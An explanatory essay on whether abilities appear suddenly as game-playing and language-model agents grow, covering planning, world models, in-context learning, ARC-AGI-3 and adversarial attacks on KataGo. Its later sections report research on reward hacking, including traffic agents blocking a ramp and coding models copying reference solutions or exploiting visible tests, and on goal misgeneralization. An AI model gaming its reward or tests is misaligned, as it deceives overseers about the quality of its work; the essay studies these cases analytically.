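The experiments show no sign that planning appears suddenly as networks get larger. DRC(1,1) also formed plans and improved them when given extra computation time, though its plans were less accurate further ahead. The residual network formed long plans too, but had to recompute them before every move. Since even the smallest of these networks planned, the experiments can't show how small a network can be and still plan.

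### Looking ahead in chess

Networks can also learn to look ahead in chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes moves in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. This transformer has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The complete engine also searches through future moves, but they tested the network without that search.

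They used puzzles whose best line of play lasts at least three moves: the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the position that altered the best move without much affecting a weaker network. They then ran the original position through the network, but replaced its internal activity for one square with the activity from the changed position.

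Replacing the activity for the square where the third move would end lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from the square where the first move ended and the square that had been changed, replacing the activity for the most influential other square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. The network was therefore using information about a future move. A probe could predict this third move with 92% accuracy.

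*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about alternative lines of play, but that its look-ahead varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned preferences can override the network's look-ahead, so the right computation doesn't guarantee the right move.

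Jenner and colleagues chose chess puzzles that their network solved and a smaller one did not, to find positions where simple rules of thumb were not enough. Only 22,500 of the original 900,000 puzzles remained. Because the puzzles were selected this way, the smaller network's failure on all of them doesn't show that look-ahead appears only in larger networks. The smaller network may look ahead in other positions, or look ahead less reliably.

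Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) directly compared transformers of different sizes in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They trained the transformers to predict how Stockfish, a chess engine that searches through future moves, would evaluate each legal move. The transformers played without search, choosing the move with the highest predicted value.

| Player | Elo in a tournament between engines | Puzzles solved |
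|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, as used for the training data | 2711 | 99.8% |

Playing strength rose by about 60 Elo points per doubling between the two smaller transformers, and by 40 points for the last doubling. Three sizes can't rule out a jump between 9 and 136 million parameters, but there is no sign of one. The largest transformer played blitz chess against humans at grandmaster level, and most positions in a new game had not occurred in its training data, so it can't have memorized its moves. It was still weaker than Stockfish, and Ruoss and colleagues suggest that closing the gap may take a better architecture or training method rather than more scale. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) points out that Ruoss and colleagues aimed to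 distil a search algorithm into a network, not to build the strongest player.

### When an agent must contain a model of its world

A general agent may have no choice but to learn how its environment works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved this for agents that can pursue a wide range of goals. In their theorem, a world model is an estimate of P(s′|s, a), the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′. They make these assumptions:

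- The environment has a finite number of situations, and the agent can get from any of them to any other. Its rules never change.
- The agent sees the complete situation and always responds in the same way to the same history and goal.
- It accepts goals that consist of up to n subgoals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences.
- For every goal of this kind, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

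Anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can then calculate an estimate P̂ whose error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability. If P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.105 for goals with 51 subgoals and 0.011 for goals with 5,001. Ten times the accuracy therefore takes goals about a hundred times as long.

The proof extracts the model from the agent's choices in a series of bets. Suppose a robot can kick a jammed door, which opens 70% of the time and then closes again. The robot's goal is either to press a red button and then succeed in at most k of ten kicks, or to press a blue button and then succeed in more than k. At k = 6, the red option would work only 35% of the time, so a capable robot presses blue. At k = 7, the red option would work 62% of the time, so it presses red. The change from blue to red shows that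 the door opens about seven times in ten. A robot whose policy lacked this information could not choose well at every k.

An agent that learns enough simple tasks must acquire a world model, and that model could in principle support other tasks in the same environment. Richens and colleagues suggest that this could explain some emergent abilities.

However, the theorem leaves most of the question open for game-playing agents. It proves that the policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. It also doesn't account for network size, so we can't use it to predict when an agent will become general enough to need a model. Many game agents pursue one fixed reward rather than a wide range of goals, and the theorem doesn't cover them. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that is optimal only at goals for the next step need not contain a model. Even a general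 agent can estimate rare events poorly.

Cifuentes extended the result to agents that choose at random or see only part of the situation, as long as δ is below 1/2. The extension covers even an agent that sees nothing, because the goals refer to the true state of the world and, after its first choice, the agent can achieve them by moving at random for as long as it takes. It has to know which bet is better, but it doesn't need to notice when it wins. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, and may fail if slow success counts for less. The discount factor in ordinary RL penalizes slowness in this way.

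### Teach the behaviour by imitation

A network may be able to represent a behaviour that reinforcement learning never finds. To separate the two, an experimenter can show the network what to do:

1. Record a person, a solver or a more capable agent performing the behaviour in many different situations.
2. Train a fresh copy of the agent's actor to predict the recorded actions, using exactly the inputs and outputs that the agent has.
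3. Let the copy act on its own in new situations and measure the behaviour directly.
4. If it fails, repeat the test with a larger network.

| Small network | Larger network | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Learns the behaviour | Not needed | The actor's capacity was not the obstacle |
| Fails | Learns the behaviour | The small network may lack capacity, or may be harder to train |
| Fails | Fails | The inputs, outputs or demonstrations are probably inadequate |

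If the network learns to do the task by copying a demonstrator, it can represent a working policy, because training has found weights that produce one. Failure is weaker evidence that the network lacks capacity. A copy that makes a fatal mistake in 1% of its steps completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time, and after a small mistake it may face situations that no demonstration covered. The demonstrator should therefore also provide the correct actions for situations the copy reaches. It should use only information that the network receives, since otherwise the copy could fail because of missing inputs rather than missing capacity.

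Guez and colleagues trained the two DRC sizes by imitation as well as by reinforcement learning. On small sets of demonstrations, both had similar training errors, so the smaller network had enough capacity to fit the demonstrations. But the larger one predicted the demonstrator's actions better on new levels.

Ruoss and colleagues' chess transformer with 9 million parameters solved 88.9% of the puzzles. AlphaZero's network, which has 27.6 million parameters and learned through self-play, solved 56.1% when it chose moves directly and 82.0% when it chose them by evaluating the resulting positions. So a network with a third of the parameters could represent better play than the larger one had learned. The comparison is loose, because the networks differ in design and AlphaZero's was meant to be used with search.

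The test covers only the actor. In an actor-critic agent, the critic also needs enough capacity, or its poor estimates will train even an adequate actor to choose the wrong actions. An experimenter can check the critic separately by training it to predict the returns that the demonstrator achieved.

To test whether a 4-layer actor can represent walking for Wang and colleagues' humanoid, an experimenter could record the 64-layer agent walking and train a 4-layer actor to copy it. Their collector experiment did not settle this, because the shallow learner received the deep agent's experience but still had to learn from it by contrastive RL. If the copy walked, 4 layers would be enough to represent walking, so the jump at greater depth would reflect what training can find. The experimenter could then continue training the copy by reinforcement learning. If it stopped walking even though training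 remained stable, the task probably does not reward walking enough.

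## Ask whether the training tasks call for the ability

A network that can represent an ability will learn it only if the ability lowers the loss or raises the reward. In the quantization model, a language model's size affects how many skills it learns, but the training text determines which skills there are to learn. An agent's training tasks determine which skills there are for it to learn.

### Many tasks in a text, few in a game

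Predicting the next word of a recipe takes different knowledge from predicting the next word of a court ruling or a page of sums. Even a rare skill has some effect on the loss. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and learning to add raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 90%. The loss on those tokens falls by ln 9, about 2.2, so the average loss falls by only 0.000022. But each time such a token comes up, the text contains the right answer, and the training update makes the model more likely to predict it.

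StarPilot never requires addition. An agent that could add would earn as many points as one that couldn't, so training doesn't reward the ability, however large the network is.

Abilities that help indirectly are harder to judge. Nobody rewarded the Sokoban agents for planning or the hide-and-seek agents for using ramps, but both abilities increased the reward. The relevant comparison is between an agent with X and the best possible agent without it. An experimenter can estimate the difference by giving the agent the benefit of X from outside:

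1. Train an agent on the task as it is.
2. Train a second agent whose input already contains what X would provide. If X is remembering which rooms it has searched, mark those rooms on a map.
3. Compare their returns. If the second agent does no better, either the task does not call for X or the first agent already has it, and a direct test of X will distinguish the two.
4. If the second agent does better, find out how often the help made a difference.

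The last step matters because the benefit may be too rare to learn from. If the map raises success from 50% to 100% in one level out of a hundred, the average success rate rises by only half a percentage point.

An agent can also rely on a shortcut instead of the ability for a long time, as Elliott and colleagues' mouse did by heading for the top-left corner.

### Which data produce in-context learning

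In-context learning, the ability to pick up a new task from examples without any change to the weights, shows how an ability can depend on the training data. GPT-3 acquired it from ordinary text. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) investigated which properties of text were responsible by replacing the text with sequences of images whose statistics the researchers could control.

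The images were handwritten characters from 1,623 classes. Each sequence contained eight characters, each followed by its label, and then a ninth character whose label the model had to predict. In the basic setup, a character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either remember the label in its weights or find the same character earlier in the sequence and copy its label.

Chan and colleagues tested the second way alone by using characters the model had never seen. Each test sequence showed four examples of each of two new characters, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random. A model that guesses between the two labels gets 50% right.

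| Property of the training data | What Chan and colleagues varied | Effect on in-context learning |
|---|---|---|
| Burstiness (items appear in clusters) | The share of sequences in which the final character had already appeared three times | Better with more such sequences |
| Many rare classes | 100 to 1,600 characters, then 12,800 with rotated and mirrored copies | Better with more classes |
| Changing meanings | Several possible labels per character, with one label used throughout a sequence | Better with more labels |
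| Variation within a class | One fixed image per character, noisy copies, or 20 people's handwriting | Mostly better with more variation |

Natural text has similar properties. A surname that is rare in general may appear ten times in one news article, and the word "bank" can mean different things in different articles.

In-context learning needed both of the first two properties, which affect whether looking back or remembering is more useful. Looking back always helps in a bursty sequence. With 1,600 classes and no clusters, it almost never helps, because the final character appears among the eight earlier ones only about 0.5% of the time. Having more classes also makes remembering harder, because each character is the final one in only one of every 1,600 sequences, rather than one in 100.

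Most models were good at one way of answering and poor at the other. Some began to learn in context but lost the ability as training continued, so a single test at the end could miss it.

The model learned in both ways when the frequency of characters followed Zipf's law with an exponent of about 1, as word frequencies do in many languages. With 12,800 classes, the ten most common account for about 29% of the data. The model could remember those ten, but looking back was still useful for the many rare characters. In-context learning declined when the distribution was more skewed than this, and the model learned only in context when all characters were equally common.

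The architecture also mattered. Chan and colleagues replaced the transformer with two kinds of recurrent network that had the same number of layers and parameters. Neither kind ever scored above 50% on new characters, even after a search over training settings.

Chan and colleagues leave open why the recurrent networks did worse. One likely reason is that attention can compare the final character directly with each earlier one, whereas a recurrent network must store all eight characters and labels before the final character determines which label is needed. This can't be the whole explanation, because the recurrent networks were also worse at storing labels in their weights. Recurrent networks can also adapt quickly in other settings. RL researchers had long trained them to do this, using tasks that change from one episode to the next.

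Most game agents train under conditions that favour remembering. Neumann and Gros found that positions in board games follow roughly Zipf's law, but a position has the same value in every game, so the agent doesn't need to work out new rules while it plays. Chan and colleagues point out that designers usually make the situations in RL environments about equally common, which removes the long tail of rare cases.

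### Agents trained on many tasks

Designers can give an agent a reason to adapt by changing what earns a reward from task to task. Suppose an agent can combine ten pairs of objects, but only one pair earns a reward, and that pair differs between tasks. The agent gets six attempts at each task and can try one pair per attempt. If it forgets everything between attempts, it earns an average of 0.6 rewards per task. If it remembers which pairs failed and repeats the one that worked, it averages 2.1. If the right pair were always the same, the agent could store it in its weights and earn all six rewards without remembering earlier attempts.

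DeepMind built XLand, a family of simulated 3D worlds, to provide this kind of variety. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) explains that an XLand task consists of a landscape with objects, a goal for each player, and the behaviour of the other players. A goal combines simple conditions, such as "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one". The agent earns a reward at every step when its goal is met.

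Their agent trained on 700,000 different games, then scored in every test task that people could solve, including versions of Capture the Flag, which it had never played. This is a low bar, because an agent scores if it meets the goal for a single moment. Further training on new tasks gives stronger evidence. After 100 million more steps, or about 30 minutes, the agent improved dramatically on tasks where agents trained from scratch often failed completely.

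Training on a varied but fixed mixture of tasks did not succeed, so Stooke and colleagues kept changing the tasks to match what the agent could currently learn.

AdA, the agent that adapts within a few attempts, trained in an extended XLand with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. This version added rules for what happens when objects touch. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish and leave a purple cube. The designers could hide some of these rules, so the agent had to discover them by experiment. During training it had one to six attempts at each task, and it kept its memory when the world reset between attempts.

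*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* reports that the agent AdA improved with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players. On the first attempt, however, it did no better than an agent that had trained on single attempts, so measuring only first attempts would have missed the adaptation.

The DeepMind team then varied size, memory and the range of tasks:

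| What they varied | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the transformer | 6 million to 265 million parameters (41 to 533 million for the whole agent) | Higher scores, with larger gains after several attempts |
| Length of memory | 600 to 4,200 steps | Higher scores, again mostly after several attempts |
| Number of training tasks | 200 million or 25 billion | Higher scores with more tasks, especially for the larger of two networks |
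| Complexity of the tasks | Simpler or more varied worlds | Simple worlds could limit the benefit of a larger network |

The last two rows directly support the argument about training tasks. Part of the benefit of a larger network depended on training it on enough varied tasks. Performance rose roughly in a straight line with both size and memory on suitable logarithmic scales, so adaptation did not suddenly appear at a certain size. The evidence is limited because most comparisons used one seed and networks of every size learned partly from the same 23-million-parameter teacher.

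Attention was important here too. A recurrent network of the same total size could not adapt in these tasks, but it achieved most of the transformer's performance when the team added an attention module.

AdA failed at a hand-designed task that people could do, in which the player had to use one object as a tool to move another. The team points out that such situations are extremely rare in XLand, so having 10⁴⁰ possible tasks doesn't help AdA learn this ability.

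Other multi-game agents of that period learned from recordings. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer (2022), with up to 200 million parameters, learned 41 Atari games from the recorded experience of other agents. DeepMind's Gato (2022), with 1.2 billion parameters, learned 604 tasks, mostly by imitation. Larger versions of both did better on their training tasks and, after further training, on new ones (unseen Atari games for the first and a robot-stacking problem for Gato). Transfer improved gradually with size, but both agents had copied behaviour that other agents or people already had, so their results aren't evidence that RL produces new abilities in a larger network.

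More recent work on in-context RL also uses recordings. *Vintix II* (2026) describes two main methods. In algorithm distillation, a transformer learns to predict the actions in recordings of other agents learning a task. Those agents improve over time, so a transformer that continues such a recording accurately has to improve too. In the other method, the decision-pretrained transformer, the transformer sees some experience from a task and learns to predict the best action. Vintix II extends this second method to many kinds of task. Both methods train the transformer on predictions that require in-context learning, so the ability is a target of the training rather than a by-product of size.

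### Superhuman play without general understanding

An agent can excel at a game and still lack an ability the game occasionally requires. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, plays far better than any human, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an agent trained specifically to beat it.

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacking agent lures KataGo into building a ring-shaped group, then surrounds and captures it. To see the danger, a player has to follow the stones all the way round the ring and count the remaining empty points next to them. KataGo often fails to detect the danger until it is too late to save the group.

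The attack worked even when KataGo used more computation during play, searching up to 10 million positions per move. It was also simple enough for an expert Go player on the research team to learn to carry out without a computer, and he convincingly beat several superhuman programs with it.

KataGo learned by playing against itself, and strong players have little reason to steer a game towards these rings. Its training therefore probably rarely required it to judge them. Adding such positions to the training data is the obvious remedy, and KataGo's developers tried it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

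- training on ring positions constructed by hand;
- repeatedly training new attackers and then training the program against them;
- replacing the network with one of a different architecture.

Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat every defence. Most of the reliable new attacks were again variations on the ring. The defended programs had apparently learned to handle particular rings without learning a rule that covers them all. Tseng and colleagues name defences that generalize poorly and a lack of diversity in training as the two main gaps.

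KataGo has still learned something about capturing stones, since it evaluates ordinary groups extremely well. But superhuman results in normal games are weak evidence that an agent has the general form of an ability. Testing for the general ability requires positions that self-play seldom produces.

### Game agents built on language models

Agents that start from a pretrained language model can now master unfamiliar games. The best evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a collection of short puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Each game shows the player a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and offers a few keys, an undo action or the ability to click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols.

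The score rewards players for finishing in few actions. For each completed level it is

(actions of a typical successful human / actions of the agent)²

with a cap slightly above the human level. An agent that needs twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for one fifteenth and the last for one third. An agent that completed only the first level of every game, as efficiently as a person, would therefore score 6.7%.

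At release, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported scores of 0.1% to 0.5% for the leading language models. They had usually failed even the first level or finished it very slowly. By the end of the year the picture was completely different:

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.5% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
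| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 81.2% | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the last three rows come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The adapted setup also keeps the model's earlier reasoning, and condenses it when it gets too long.

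These scores look like a dramatic case of emergence when plotted against time, but the test setup changed as well as the networks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) compared the two setups using the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had solved any level after the first. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its earlier reasoning was preserved, so the previous setup had hidden an ability the model already had.

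Reasoning effort also affected the scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% on the standard setup with medium effort and 62.7% with maximum effort, using the same weights. Squaring the efficiency also makes any improvement look steeper. Models improved a lot between March and November, even on the standard setup, but they were successive generations with different training, so the results do not show a jump with size.

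### How small agents fared on the same kind of game

Before the release, a preview competition in 2025 used three public games for development and three hidden ones for the final test. The winner, StochasticGoose from Tufa Labs, was a network with four convolutional layers. It used RL to learn which actions would change the picture, and tried those actions more often. It completed 18 levels and scored 12.58%. The runner-up built a map of the screens it had seen and the actions that led from one to another, and scored 6.71%.

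The score of 12.58% can't be compared with the language models' 0.5% a few months later, because the hidden games and the scoring rule were different. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), the preview ranked agents by the number of levels they completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. An agent could take up to 96,000 steps per game. The ARC Prize Foundation describes both top entries as informed search, which explores as many actions as possible in the hope of finding a winning combination by chance. Under the later rule, an agent that made thousands of exploratory moves would score close to zero.

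Tufa Labs then changed its approach. Its next entry, The Duck, used an open-weight language model with 27 billion parameters, which wrote Python programs to study each game. The Duck won the first milestone prize in June 2026. ARC Prize reports that the top three entries all used language models. The Duck's developers credited their gains to better base models and using images rather than to hand-designed tools.

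A later entry did even better without RL training on the test games. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Its language model tests ideas about a game with short series of actions, then saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful programs in files. The system learns about a new game only through these files and the model's context, while the model's weights stay fixed.

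Small networks trained from scratch can solve some abstract puzzles. Faisal mentions one with 76 million parameters that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2. But the puzzles in that earlier test don't move or respond, so the result is weak evidence about whether an RL agent could learn to explore an unknown game.

### What the language model brings to the game

A language model that starts an ARC-AGI-3 game has already been trained on descriptions of games, explanations of puzzles and a lot of computer code. The designers excluded words and familiar symbols from the games, but a player can still use general knowledge about how to form and test a hypothesis. GPT-6 Astra represented the rules of unfamiliar games as logical statements and invented a shorthand to track them. Human writing is full of such notations, but a convolutional agent trained only on pixels and points has never encountered one.

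Training may also have included data from the benchmark itself. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning correctly matched numbers to the benchmark's colours, although the prompt had not mentioned this colour code. The Foundation took this as strong evidence that the model had seen ARC data in training. ARC-AGI-3 keeps its test games hidden to reduce this problem, but developers could still train a model on many similar games.

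The success of such an agent therefore shows that a network with these abilities can use them to play games, but not that playing games would have produced them. To test that, an experimenter would have to train a network of the same size and design on games alone, starting from random weights. If it also learned to form and test hypotheses about unfamiliar rules, training on text would not be necessary for these abilities. AdA is the closest example, and its designers had to build billions of tasks that rewarded experimentation.

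### Can reinforcement learning add abilities to a language model?

One objection is that today's language models are also trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, so some of their abilities may come from it. Researchers disagree about how much it adds.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared language models before and after RL on problems with checkable answers. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but as the number of attempts grew, the original models caught up and then solved more of the problems. This suggests that RL mostly made the models more likely to give solutions they could already produce.

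This could be mistaken for a new ability. A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts. If RL raises the success rate to 80%, a test with one attempt per problem shows a large improvement, even though the model could already solve the problem before RL.

On the other side, *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that much longer RL training on a wider range of problems let a model solve problems that the original model had failed on every attempt. Huang, Wen and colleagues' one-layer transformer also gained a new ability through RL when it learned to chain steps it could already do. Both sides can be right if short training mainly selects existing solutions and longer training on suitable problems combines existing skills into new ones.

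*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) uses RL to train the ability that matters most for unfamiliar games, learning from earlier attempts. A language model plays several episodes of the same game in a row, and training maximizes its total reward across them, so the model does better if it learns from the early episodes. It trains on games such as Minesweeper and blackjack and is tested on others, such as mazes and the code-breaking game Mastermind. These games differ so much that a fixed strategy from one is of little use in another. As with AdA, the training tasks reward adaptation.

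If RL does add abilities in this way, a game agent could gain them too, but the language model starts with a large advantage. RL can only reinforce a behaviour that the agent sometimes produces. A pretrained model may try a sensible experiment in one game out of fifty, while a network with random weights may need millions of games to try one. To measure how much this advantage matters, an experimenter could run the same RL training on the pretrained network and on a copy with its weights scrambled. If only the pretrained network learned to adapt, its success would depend on what it had learned from text, and would give no reason to expect the same from an agent trained only on games.

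## Apply the checks to unwanted behaviour

Researchers often use small game agents to study whether an AI system will pursue the wrong goal, because these agents take little compute to train and their behaviour is easy to watch. A larger agent may then seem safe if the small one behaves well, or dangerous if it misbehaves. Either inference can be wrong, and the checks that apply to useful abilities also show where it fails.

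### Agents that exploit a flawed reward

Designers can rarely write down a reward that captures everything they want, so they train the agent on a proxy, a simpler reward that usually rises and falls with the true one. An agent is reward hacking when it earns a high proxy reward in a way that defeats the designers' purpose.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable agents do this more. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated environments and scored every agent on the true reward as well:

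- In a traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars regulate the flow among human drivers. The true reward depends mainly on commute times, and one proxy uses average speed instead.
- In a pandemic simulator, the agent decides how strict a lockdown should be. One proxy leaves out the political cost.
- In a medical simulator, the agent gives insulin to patients with type 1 diabetes.
- In the Atari game Riverraid, the agent flies a plane along a river and shoots at enemies.

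They varied the agents' capability in four ways:

| Capability | How they varied it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Network size | Smaller and larger networks in all four environments | True reward fell with size for five of the nine proxies |
| Training time | More training steps in Riverraid | Higher proxy reward, lower true reward |
| Action resolution | Finer control of the cars' acceleration | Similar proxy reward, lower true reward |
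| Observation noise | More testing of the population in the pandemic | Similar proxy reward, slightly lower true reward |

For four of the five proxies that did harm, the true reward fell sharply past a certain network size, and the agents' behaviour changed visibly. In the traffic task, larger networks kept the self-driving cars still, which let the other cars drive faster. Someone who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen acceptable commute times. When the reward is flawed, good behaviour in a small agent is therefore weak evidence that a larger one will behave well.

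### Why the true reward can fall while the proxy rises smoothly

A simplified motorway shows how this can happen. Suppose 20 cars have to travel 1,500 metres, and two of them are waiting on an on-ramp. If they merge, everyone slows to 15 metres per second and each commute takes 100 seconds. If a self-driving car blocks the ramp, the other 18 cars travel at 20 metres per second and arrive after 75 seconds, but the two on the ramp never move. The average speed is then 18 metres per second instead of 15. But if the simulation ends after 1,000 seconds and records that time as the commute for each stranded car, the average commute is 167.5 seconds instead of 100.

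Suppose also that blocking takes skill. An attempt succeeds with probability c, and a failed attempt slows everyone to 10 metres per second. Trying to block then gives an expected average speed of 18c + 10(1 − c), or 10 + 8c. This is higher than the speed from merging when c exceeds 0.625.

| Skill at blocking (c) | Strategy with the higher proxy | Average speed | Average commute |
|---|---|---|---|
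| 0.50 | Merge | 15.0 | 100 seconds |
| 0.60 | Merge | 15.0 | 100 seconds |
| 0.65 | Block | 15.2 | 161 seconds |
| 0.80 | Block | 16.4 | 164 seconds |
| 1.00 | Block | 18.0 | 168 seconds |

At the point where the agent switches strategy, both strategies earn the same proxy reward, so the proxy curve doesn't jump. The true reward can still jump there, because the agent doesn't choose its strategy by true reward. A forecast based on the proxy would miss that jump.

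This jump reflects a real change in behaviour, unlike one that comes only from the metric, but the metric still determines how large it looks. For example, if the simulation ran for 10,000 seconds, the average commute with a fully blocked ramp would be 1,067.5 seconds. The share of episodes in which the agent blocks the ramp measures the change better. The example also does not depend on network size, since finer control or longer training could raise c just as well.

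### The checks applied to reward hacking

A fall in true reward could also mean that training had failed. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, provide evidence against this. They trained agents in three of the same environments with five seeds each, and compared them with a base policy, such as a standard model of human driving. By their definition, a proxy has to correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and reward hacking occurs if training on the proxy leaves the agent with a lower true reward than the base policy. These are their median true rewards:

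| Environment | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the proxy, staying close to the base policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −930 | −1,150 |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −2.7 | −11.2 |
| Glucose | −72,600 | −599,000 | −43,400 | −47,600 |

Agents trained on the true reward beat the base policy everywhere, so the training method could find good behaviour when given the right reward. The last column shows agents that Laidlaw and colleagues penalized for entering situations that the base policy rarely reaches, such as an indefinitely blocked ramp. The penalty removed the hacking, so a capable agent does not have to cause harm, even when trained on a flawed proxy.

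Applied to the experiments of Pan and colleagues, the checks give these results:

| Check | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | The true reward can exaggerate the fall, but the agents also did something different | The change is real |
| Time or size | Larger networks hacked more, but so did agents that trained for longer in Riverraid | Unsettled, since smaller networks might find the same exploits later |
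| Trainability | The proxy reward rose, and agents trained on the true reward did well | Failed training is an unlikely explanation |
| Representation | Holding a car still on a ramp takes little computation | Smaller networks can probably represent it, which an imitation test could confirm |
| Tasks | The proxy pays for the exploit directly | The training calls for the behaviour |

The last row makes this case much stronger than most predictions of emergent abilities. The agent gets more reward by behaving this way, so we don't have to assume that the behaviour is a by-product of size. The size at which it appears is less informative because it may depend on the training budget.

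### Larger language models can hack less

Evidence from language models often points the other way. *Kevin* (2025) describes training a model to write fast programs for graphics processors. In early experiments, smaller models, including one with 7 billion parameters, often hacked the reward, for instance by copying the reference solution. The developers switched to a 32-billion-parameter model to prevent this, but still had to block some exploits with stricter checks.

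*SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' scores on tests they can see with their scores on hidden tests. Nearly all the models did very well on the visible tests but worse on the hidden ones. The gap was smaller for stronger models, though never zero. Some of it may arise because weaker models can't build a complete working program, rather than because they exploit the tests.

The difficulty of the honest solution probably explains much of the difference. Suppose a model tries an exploit and an honest solution equally often, and the exploit works 20% of the time. If the honest solution works 1% of the time, about 95% of the rewards reinforce the exploit. If a stronger model's honest solution works 60% of the time, that share falls to 25%. In the motorway example, the honest strategy is easy and the exploit takes skill, so more capability favours the exploit.

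Two experiments support this explanation. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five language models on text games, and most hacked more as the games got harder. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports that language models in training can solve problems honestly for a while and then return to hacking. Easier problems prevented the return in one of two models. Limiting how many correct solutions could contribute to each update made the return happen earlier in both. The network stayed the same size throughout, so this was a jump during training, and it depended on how much reward honest solutions could earn.

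The onset may also be predictable, even if it looks sudden on a graph. *SimHack* (2026) presents a simulation fitted to reference training runs of language models. The simulation forecast which other runs would start hacking earlier, including runs with models of a different size.

When a small agent hacks its reward, it shows that the reward is flawed. Whether a larger agent will hack it more or less depends on whether the exploit is harder than the intended solution.

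### The wrong goal with the right reward

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this in the game CoinRun, where the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

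Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal other than the intended one. Unlike a reward hacker, which scores well on the reward it was trained on, this agent scores badly on that reward once the coin moves. The return alone isn't enough to identify the problem, because an agent that falls into the first pit also scores zero. The researchers therefore counted separately how often the agent died or got stuck and how often it reached the end without the coin. They also calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would run into it by accident.

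The result was consistent across seeds and involved no threshold in size. The researchers changed the training levels, not the size of the network. When they placed the coin at random in just 2% of the levels, the agent went for the coin far more often in testing. A replication, *CoinRun* (2023), used 100,000 training levels, so 2% would be 2,000 levels. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

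A larger network would have had the same problem with the original levels. Running to the right and running to the coin earned the same reward in every level, so the rewards could not show a network of any size which one the designers meant. A larger network might still learn to go to the coin, since networks differ in which features they learn most easily. Even the actor and the critic in CoinRun differed. The critic gave its highest values to situations beside the end wall, with or without a coin. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall.

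These preferences are hard to guess in advance. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so it had generalized by colour. Brown and Young (2026) also trained maze agents on coloured shapes in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, but theirs generalized more by shape.

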